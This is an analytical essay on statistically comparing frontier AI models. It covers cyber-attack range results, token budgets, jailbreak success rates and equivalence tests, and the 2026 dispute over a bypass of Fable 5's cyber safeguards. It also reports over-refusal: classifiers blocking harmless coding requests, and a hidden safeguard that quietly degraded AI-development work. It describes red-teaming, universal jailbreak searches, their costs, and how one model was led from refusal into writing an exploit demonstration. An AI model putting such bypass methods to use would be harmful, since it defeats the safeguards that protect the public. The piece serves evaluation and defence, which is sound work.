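Ten runs of 32 steps also shouldn't be treated as 320 separate trials. A model that gets stuck early has little chance to attempt the later steps, so the proper unit is the run. Even if all seven unfinished runs had stopped at the same point, Mythos Preview's ten totals would have a standard deviation of about 6.9 steps. If Opus 4.6's totals varied by the same amount, a t-test (the usual test for a difference between two averages) would give a p-value of about 0.07. The difference in step counts is in the same direction as the difference in completed runs, but falls slightly short of significance by itself.

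AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and published the results in May. This checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. No model had finished "Cooling Tower" before. The earlier checkpoint had failed on it, but AISI had cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the office-network part of the range.

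The p-values for "The Last Ones" are as follows:

| Comparison | Successes | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint and Opus 4.6 | 3 of 10, 0 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint and Opus 4.6 | 6 of 10, 0 of 10 | 0.01 |
| Newer and earlier Mythos Preview checkpoints | 6 of 10, 3 of 10 | 0.37 |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-5.5 | 6 of 10, 3 of 10 | 0.37 |

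The newer checkpoint was thus clearly better than Opus 4.6 at this task. The direct comparison doesn't show that it was also clearly better than the earlier checkpoint, even though the earlier one had not passed the same test. The better evidence of improvement between the checkpoints is "Cooling Tower", which only the newer one is known to be able to finish. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what the best models can do. The research group Epoch AI likewise found that people had reached conflicting conclusions about Mythos Preview partly because they relied on tests of different versions.

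These results don't measure success against a typical company, because the ranges had no defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI also gave Mythos Preview network access and told it to attack. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure how the model would do against good defences.

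### The Astra models on Zero Energy

AISI next built a series of harder ranges, the hardest of which is called Zero Energy. Unlike "The Last Ones", which contains a route that AISI deliberately left open for models to find, Zero Energy has no planted route and has stronger security controls. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI states in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it aimed to test whether a model could find and exploit an attack path by itself in a company network that had been through a security review.

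AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models, all tested with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Even if Sol had made only two attempts, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.01. Elicitation might still explain part of it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The result shows that the Astra models are much better at this task under these conditions, but it doesn't show whether Sol could do it at all.

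The transcripts suggest that the Astra models also worked differently, which a pass rate could not have shown. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. A model with a 78% rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. The same calculation puts GPT-6 Astra's rate at 76% or higher, based on its 11 completed runs. Leaving out its twelfth run is fair if the fault had nothing to do with the model. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, the lower limit would have fallen from 76% to 66%.

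These limits apply only to the Zero Energy network. Twelve runs are good evidence about that network, but for estimating how often GPT-6.2 Astra could break into company networks in general, the sample size is one. Zero Energy was also unusual. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching and responding.

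A misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively began in the position of an attacker who had already gained a foothold. AISI plans to separate the two stages in the next version of the range by starting some runs outside the network and others inside it.

The mistake weakens the claim that the Astra models can break in from outside. It matters less for the comparison with Sol, the older model, provided that Sol had the same head start. An error that affects every model equally can still hide or exaggerate a difference between them, but this one made the range easier and Sol still couldn't solve it.

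The missing security team may matter more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several skills. Their evasion scores were almost identical, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. A range with nobody to evade would measure the skills that improved but leave out evasion. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", whereas AISI considers its own results to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. One of OpenAI's criteria for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target. The two findings are compatible if "hardened" covers several levels of difficulty and Zero Energy is below the highest.

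### When every new model passes

Zero Energy separates the Astra models from Sol very well but hardly separates them from each other, because both have perfect scores (12 out of 12 and 11 out of 11). GPT-6 Astra could fail one run in ten on average and still have a 31% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra might be somewhat more reliable without the pass rates showing it. A test that every new model passes is called saturated. It can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but it can't rank the models above that level.

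Many tests are now saturated, meaning that the best models score at or near the maximum. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench hacking benchmark, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test and 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Its successor cannot improve on the ExploitBench score. Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working exploits out of 250 on Anthropic's Firefox test, so a later model could produce at most five more. Averages can also hide saturation if a test suite mixes easy and hard tasks. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual network-attack tasks, against 94% for Sol. Those six points understate the difference, because Astra could not have scored any higher. On harder scenarios the gap was larger, and Astra solved one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

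AISI had the same problem with its shorter hacking tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Success rates without the cap are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon, so its estimates depend on a cap that makes the models worse at the tasks.

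A tester can build harder tasks instead, but this is slow, and the tasks may not stay hard for long. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Time and cost can still distinguish models that always succeed. Constantin gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model took a little over a third of the time and cost about 60% less, and an attacker would benefit from both. But time and cost are imperfect measures of ability, because the time depends partly on how fast the developer's servers run the model, and the cost depends on what the developer charges. The much-quoted run of 5 hours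 and 18 minutes, at about $50, was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest, so comparing it with another model's median would be unfair.

### How the computing budget changes the score

A model that may use more tokens can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. AISI therefore describes capability as a curve, with the score rising as the token budget grows. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, a better-funded attacker might get further than the tester did.

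Unequal token budgets can make equally capable models look different, or hide a real difference between them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that might go from 5% success at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, two copies of the same model would score about 11 points apart if one had four times the budget of the other. A new model that was 11 points better than its predecessor at equal budgets would score about the same if it got a quarter of the tokens.

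Equal budgets can also hide a difference between models if they are too small. The longer a task would take a skilled human, the more tokens an AI agent needs to do it. AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which are often the ones that would distinguish a new model from an old one. No model that AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 would both have scored 0 out of 10.

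Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. Until about November 2025, many models soon lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens helped little. AISI and Irregular then found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. For frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increases the estimated time horizon on short hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI also found that progress over the past year looked about 60% steeper at the higher of those two limits. A tester who keeps the same small budget every year for consistency will therefore underestimate how fast models are improving.

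More tokens don't help with everything. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying out an exploit. METR found modest gains beyond 5 million tokens with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which also suggests that performance on some software tasks levels off early. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) concludes that a raw score is fine if, given a reasonable budget, more spending would barely raise it, but that a measure has to account for spending if more would still bring large gains.

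Irregular has proposed one such measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Ten attempts at $100 each with three successes would give about $333. With a very small budget the figure is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. A tester can compare two models using the budget at which each has its lowest cost per success, which avoids penalising a model that needs longer runs but succeeds more often.

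Money is seldom the main obstacle to a fair budget. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, so 350 attempts would cost about $3,500. Time can be a bigger problem. According to Constantin, AISI's pre-launch tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, which is 96 hours at most. Twelve runs at the median of 15.4 hours would take about 185 hours one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. With a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra, only two typical runs would fit back to back in the same four days.

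## Testing whether a new model's safeguards are as vulnerable as the last one's

Testers compare a new model's vulnerability with its predecessor's by attacking both with their safeguards on, using the same attacks, harmful requests and rule for judging success. A gain in capability does little to predict the result. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models withstood attacks from a public competition. AISI found that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

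### What testers measure

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on rates that don't measure the same thing. As in capability tests, counting any success among several tries inflates the rate, so an attack that works 2% of the time would score about 64% with 50 tries per request. A lenient grader also inflates it, for example by counting answers that are willing but wrong. AISI warns that its measure of compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

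The success rate also doesn't show how broadly a jailbreak works. Suppose a tester tries ten jailbreaks on ten harmful requests each, and 10 of the 100 attempts succeed. Each jailbreak could have worked on one request, or one could have worked on all ten and the rest on none. The rate is 10% either way, but an attacker would much rather have a universal jailbreak, one that works on every request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's attacks on frontier models, Davies says a universal jailbreak also has to keep the model giving accurate information over the many exchanges a harmful project would need.

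Testers define a "universal" jailbreak in different ways. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, requires a jailbreak to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology. Anthropic uses the word for a jailbreak that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. A statement that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless it includes the definition they used.

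Testers can also measure how much harm a jailbreak enables beyond what an attacker could already do with other tools. Anthropic drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks after a dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026. The scale adds up scores for the capability an attacker gains, the range of tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it. If the capability gain is zero, the finding gets the lowest rating regardless of the other scores.

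Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Likewise, a bypass of a new model can score lower than the same bypass of its predecessor did if other tools have since become able to do the same thing.

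### How much work it takes to break a safeguard

AISI measured how much expert effort it took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts needed 10 minutes for the older system, using an attack that was already public. The newer system required a new attack and over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well.

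AISI doesn't name the systems, so they may not be a model and its successor from the same developer. The comparison also seems to rest on one search per system, and search times vary a lot. If the two systems were equally hard to break, with the same small chance of success in every minute, two single searches would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a 40-fold gap. A tenfold gap would be much less convincing, because luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time.

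Davies, who presented the same figures, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. His team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to break the same model's safeguards on other kinds of harmful request. A claim that a new model is many times harder to break is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of misuse.

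Attackers also improve. The time an expert needed to break last year's safeguards reflects last year's techniques, so a fair comparison requires testing the old model again with current ones. The order of testing also matters, because an expert who starts with the old model can apply what they learn to the new one. Having half the team start with each model would mostly correct for this.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports running the same automated attacks against four frontier models and estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cyber alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than $300 was enough. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost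 more than $14,000, over 200 times the figure for Grok.

These results compare rival models at one point in time, so they don't update AISI's 40-fold figure. But the method would suit a comparison between successive models, because an automated search can be repeated on both without fatigue or learning from the first affecting the second. The drawback is that real attackers learn. FAR.AI's estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

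### What a failed search shows

An unsuccessful search for vulnerabilities is stronger evidence when it includes more attempts. If each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attempts and no successes, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%.

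*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's technical report, describes a search through 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided candidates. If none of the 1,000 random candidates works, the 3/n rule puts the share that would work below about 0.3%, so an attacker picking at random would need more than 330 tries on average to find one. FAR.AI's $14,000 figure is a similar statistical lower bound. The report also corrects for redundant candidates, which matters because near-copies tend to fail together. If the 1,000 candidates amounted to only 250 distinct ideas, the limit would rise to 1.2%.

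A success rate below 1% may still be too high when an attacker can try many times. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The model's safety then depends largely on whether the developer notices and bans a person who keeps sending suspicious requests, which the success rate doesn't measure.

The rule is less reliable when attackers learn from their failures, because their chances improve as they go. Suppose a tester starts with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and spends 300 attempts working out how the safeguards react. There is about a 74% chance that all 300 fail, in which case the tester will report a success rate below 1%. If the lessons from those failures raise the chance per attempt to 5%, another 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. AISI's search took seven hours,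 and a team that gave up after six would have reported no universal jailbreak in a system that had one.

The limit also applies only to the kind of attack the tester tried. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, someone has since found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Both findings can be true, because FAR.AI had deliberately held some attacks back. It had also warned that a model with no universal jailbreak on its leaderboard was "not certified secure".

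### Showing that two models are equally vulnerable

Developers often want to show that a new model is no easier to break than its predecessor. A tester who attacks both and finds no statistically significant difference can't conclude that they are equally vulnerable, because a small test will usually miss a real difference. If 5 of 50 attacks succeed on the old model and 10 of 50 on the new one, the success rate has doubled, yet Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.26.

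An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two models differ by enough to matter, and the tester needs evidence to reject it. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then tries to rule out anything larger. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The tester must reject both the hypothesis that the new model is worse by at least the margin and the hypothesis that it is better by at least the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

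If 20 of 200 attacks succeed on each model, the standard error of the difference in success rates is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a 90% interval of about plus or minus 5 points. If 5 of 50 attacks succeed on each model, the success rate is still 10%, but the interval is about plus or minus 10 points. The table applies a margin of 5 points to these and two other invented results.

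| Old model | New model | 90% interval for the increase, in points | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 | −4.9 to 4.9 | Yes, barely |
| 20 of 200 | 21 of 200 | −4.5 to 5.5 | Not shown |
| 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | −9.9 to 9.9 | Not shown |
| 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 | −1.6 to 21.6 | Not shown |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but only one result shows equivalence, and it would not have done so with one more success on the new model. If attempts truly succeed 10% of the time on both models, a tester needs about 620 attempts on each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. A tester who only wants to rule out that the new model is worse needs just one of the equivalence test's two parts, which reduces the number to about 450.

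Reaching such numbers usually takes automation. Six days after Fable 5's launch, the Italian research institute AI4I published the results of a large automated attack campaign against that model and the older Claude Opus 4.8. Its *Jailbreaks and frontier models* (2026) describes the campaign as one of Europe's first independent assessments of this kind.

The choice of margin is a judgment about harm, and testers should make it before they see the results. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* recommends a 3-point threshold for catching regressions before a new model is deployed, based on the largest margin of error in its single-turn tests. This helps avoid false alarms, but it doesn't mean a 3-point increase is harmless.

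For the most dangerous requests, percentage points are probably the wrong unit for the margin. If an attack's success rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the increase is less than one percentage point, but the average number of attempts an attacker needs falls from 1,000 to 100. A limit on the ratio between the two models' success rates would catch this. When Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5, readers need both the margin and the interval to know how similar it has shown the two models to be.

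### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it judged in the system card that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

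Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

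David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, set out the administration's case the next day, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken the guardrails between the consumer model and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and by Sacks's account Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious, and pointed out that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

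Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter to Anthropic. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Export control experts questioned the legal basis, because the regulations don't generally cover remote access to a model.

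In July, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he answered (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that does such evaluations. He also confirmed there had been no interagency review. The government doesn't appear to have published its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how much the Amazon report contributed.

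### Anthropic's reply and the Moussouris review

Anthropic responded on the day of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. It also argued that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

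Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two more weeks of work, reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

The thousands of hours are evidence of effort, but the 3/n rule can't be applied to them because hours are not independent attempts, and several teams may have spent many of them trying the same obvious things. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* gives a lower figure of 1,000 hours, which is still over 100 times as long as AISI needed to break the better-defended system in its 40-fold comparison. That much time is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but it doesn't show whether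 narrower ones existed. Anthropic had expected narrower ones to be found.

Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris to review the Amazon paper. She runs the security company Luta Security, helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She reports in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused the initial request but eventually helped. She regarded that help as ordinary defensive work and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders.

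Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so others could not easily check her account. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". She said her colleagues who signed hadn't read the paper. They have plenty of experience with other tools, so their support is evidence about how Fable 5 compares with those tools, but not about what Amazon found.

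### Whether a safeguard failed and whether it mattered

The two sides were mostly answering different questions. Sacks was concerned with whether a safeguard had failed, and it had, because Fable 5 gave help that its classifiers were supposed to block. Anthropic accepts this, although it classes the jailbreak as minor. The company's list of what the classifiers should block includes exploit development, so the demonstration exploit seems to have gone beyond the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. This makes it hard to accept Moussouris's claim that there was no bypass.

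Anthropic and Moussouris were more concerned with whether the failure added any risk. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, an attacker gains nothing by getting it from Fable 5. On Anthropic's draft scale, a capability gain of zero would make the finding informational. This argument is convincing for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, even though Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

The government's underlying worry was that people could use the bypass to reach capabilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such capability, but this doesn't fully answer the worry. Weaker models could find all the vulnerabilities in the report, so those findings couldn't have revealed a capability unique to Mythos. A better test would have applied the technique to vulnerabilities that Mythos can find and weaker models can't. CAISI or Anthropic may have done this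 during the negotiations, but neither seems to have published a result.

Judging a failure only by the risk it adds also gives developers little reason to strengthen their safeguards, because each can excuse a weak one by saying that its rivals' models give the same help. Added risk works well as a test for whether to withdraw a product in an emergency, but less well for deciding what standard the whole industry should meet.

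The dispute also shows why counting jailbreaks is a bad way to compare a model with its predecessor. Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws without a bypass, and nobody called that a jailbreak because its safeguards weren't supposed to prevent it. Anthropic had made Fable 5's safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway, much larger than in any earlier launch. A model that is supposed to refuse more requests gives testers more chances to find a failure. Fable 5 would therefore look worse than Opus 4.8 by a simple count, even though it was harder to get help from Fable 5 on these requests. Testers can avoid this by checking both models against the same list of harmful outputs, whatever each was designed to block.

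### The return of Fable 5 with a new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models when he announced the decision, which fits his original concern about who might obtain them. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that he also reserved the right, in his letter, to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

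According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers were apparently less troubled by the original safeguards than the order implied. Only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view seems to be public.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. This result covers one known technique, and attackers can vary what they do or keep trying until monitoring stops them.

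The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic acknowledged this drawback when it brought Fable 5 back but did not quantify it. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that defenders now get a weaker model for everyday work, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Her earlier prediction was half right, because Anthropic did block the technique but made the model less useful to defenders.

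Any comparison of safeguards should therefore include false alarms. A classifier that blocked every request would have an attack success rate of zero, and a new model would pass an equivalence test even if it matched its predecessor's robustness only by refusing twice as much legitimate work. Testers can check for this by sending both models the same harmless requests and reporting how many each one blocks.

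## What outsiders can establish without the developer's help

Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, but it could hardly have stopped the institute from testing Fable 5.1 through an ordinary account. A company that sells a model to the public can close a critic's account, but a colleague can usually send the same prompts from another account.

Outsiders also test the product that people use, with its system prompt, classifiers and fallback in place, whereas a pre-release tester may get a configuration that never goes on sale. Anyone who doubts an outsider's result can run the same tasks without asking the developer for anything.

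Public testing has serious limits. It starts only after a model's release and stops if the model becomes unavailable. While export controls kept Fable 5 offline in June 2026, nobody could repeat a test on it. Public testing also excludes restricted models such as Mythos and any model that a company uses only internally. Even when a model is public, its safeguards block outsiders from measuring what it can do in the most dangerous subjects.

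### The trouble with testing Fable 5

Several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI model engineering. Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, but the API, which most evaluators used, refused them. Evaluators could then count the task as a failure or have Opus 4.8 retry it.

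The switch was easy to miss because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded it in a separate log event and not in the answer. Evaluators who wanted results from Fable 5 alone had to search the logs and remove the tasks that Opus 4.8 had answered.

The share of tasks affected depended heavily on the subject:

| Test | Who reported the rate | Refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests | Artificial Analysis | About 8% |
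| Humanity's Last Exam | Artificial Analysis | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | The test's evaluators | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI | Nearly 100% |
| ProgramBench | A chart in The Batch | 100% |

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before launch, so it must have had early access from Anthropic, but its tests were subject to the same classifiers as everyone else's use. It included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score. Fable 5 ranked first on the index with 64.9, which was 3.5% above Opus 4.8.

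Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and one with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second by the first method, but scored 55.56% and came 94th by the second. If the classifiers flagged the same questions both times, Fable 5 refused between about 38% and 44% of the full set. It refused at most 44% because it answered 55.56% correctly, and at least 38% because Opus 4.8 supplied the other 37.62 points. On the overall Vals Index, the choice of method changed the score by only 0.22 points, presumably because few of the index's tasks touch the flagged subjects.

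Data retention was a separate obstacle, because anyone who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, therefore declined to run its verified evaluation on a private set of questions. It offered to post results if it could test without handing the questions over. Storing prompts doesn't mean training on them, but a test organiser can't check what happens to stored questions, and a leak would spoil the test for every later model.

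### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic's restriction on AI development work caused a separate dispute. In the original system card, Anthropic said that recent models could accelerate their own development, so it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. Its terms of service already banned people from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic argued that enforcing the ban through a safeguard "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Unlike the cyber and biology safeguards, this one would be invisible to users.

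Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations. He thought those figures were good but objected that many more people would now suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. The figures are less reassuring for a tester, because a benchmark of AI research tasks might consist almost entirely of the targeted requests. Testers can set aside refusals and fallbacks they can see, but if a hidden safeguard lowers the score, they will probably attribute the result to the model itself.

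Anthropic soon replaced the hidden safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model, like the ones for other subjects. The change appears in the card's changelog under 11 June, two days after the launch.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That is too strong, because a tester can still measure performance on the tasks that the model answered and put limits on the rest. The paper adds that any score with the classifiers on can become outdated, because Anthropic can retune them at any time. This is right, and it weakens one of the main advantages of public testing. Fable 5 came back in July with a new classifier that blocked more harmless coding requests, so someone who repeated a June test might have got a different score from the same weights.

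### What a blended score shows

Suppose a tester gives a new model a set of tasks, and 40% of them fall back to an older model, which solves 30% of those. If the total score is 54%, the older model contributed 0.4 × 30 = 12 percentage points and the new model contributed the other 42. The new model answered 60% of the tasks, so it solved 42/60, or 70%, of the ones it answered.

Nobody knows how it would have done on the tasks it never answered. If it had failed all of them, its score on the whole set would be 42%. If it had solved all of them, the score would be 42 + 40 = 82%. One run therefore supports several quite different statements:

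| What the tester reports | Score |
|---|---|
| Refusals counted as failures | 42% |
| Blended score | 54% |
| Only the tasks the new model answered | 70% |
| The new model's own score on all tasks | Between 42% and 82% |

The width of that last range always equals the fallback rate, so a rate of 8% leaves a tolerable 8 points of uncertainty. On ProgramBench the rate was 100%, so the range covers the whole scale and the result provides no information about Fable 5.

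Blending also shrinks the new model's apparent lead. Suppose the older model, running alone, solves 50% of the tasks that the new one answered. Its total is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42%. The new model then looks 12 points better, which is only 60% of its 20-point lead on the tasks it answered itself, because the other 40% of tasks fell back to the older model.

The 70% may overstate how well the new model would do on the full test, because the flagged tasks may be harder than the others. Results from a third model that answered every task can help to check this. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks with verifiable outcomes, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 24.0% overall, so the flagged tasks were about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the rest. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered, against 15.8% for Opus 4.8. If the flagged tasks were of ordinary difficulty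 for Fable 5 too, it would have scored around 23% on the full test by itself, slightly above its composite score of 22.0%.

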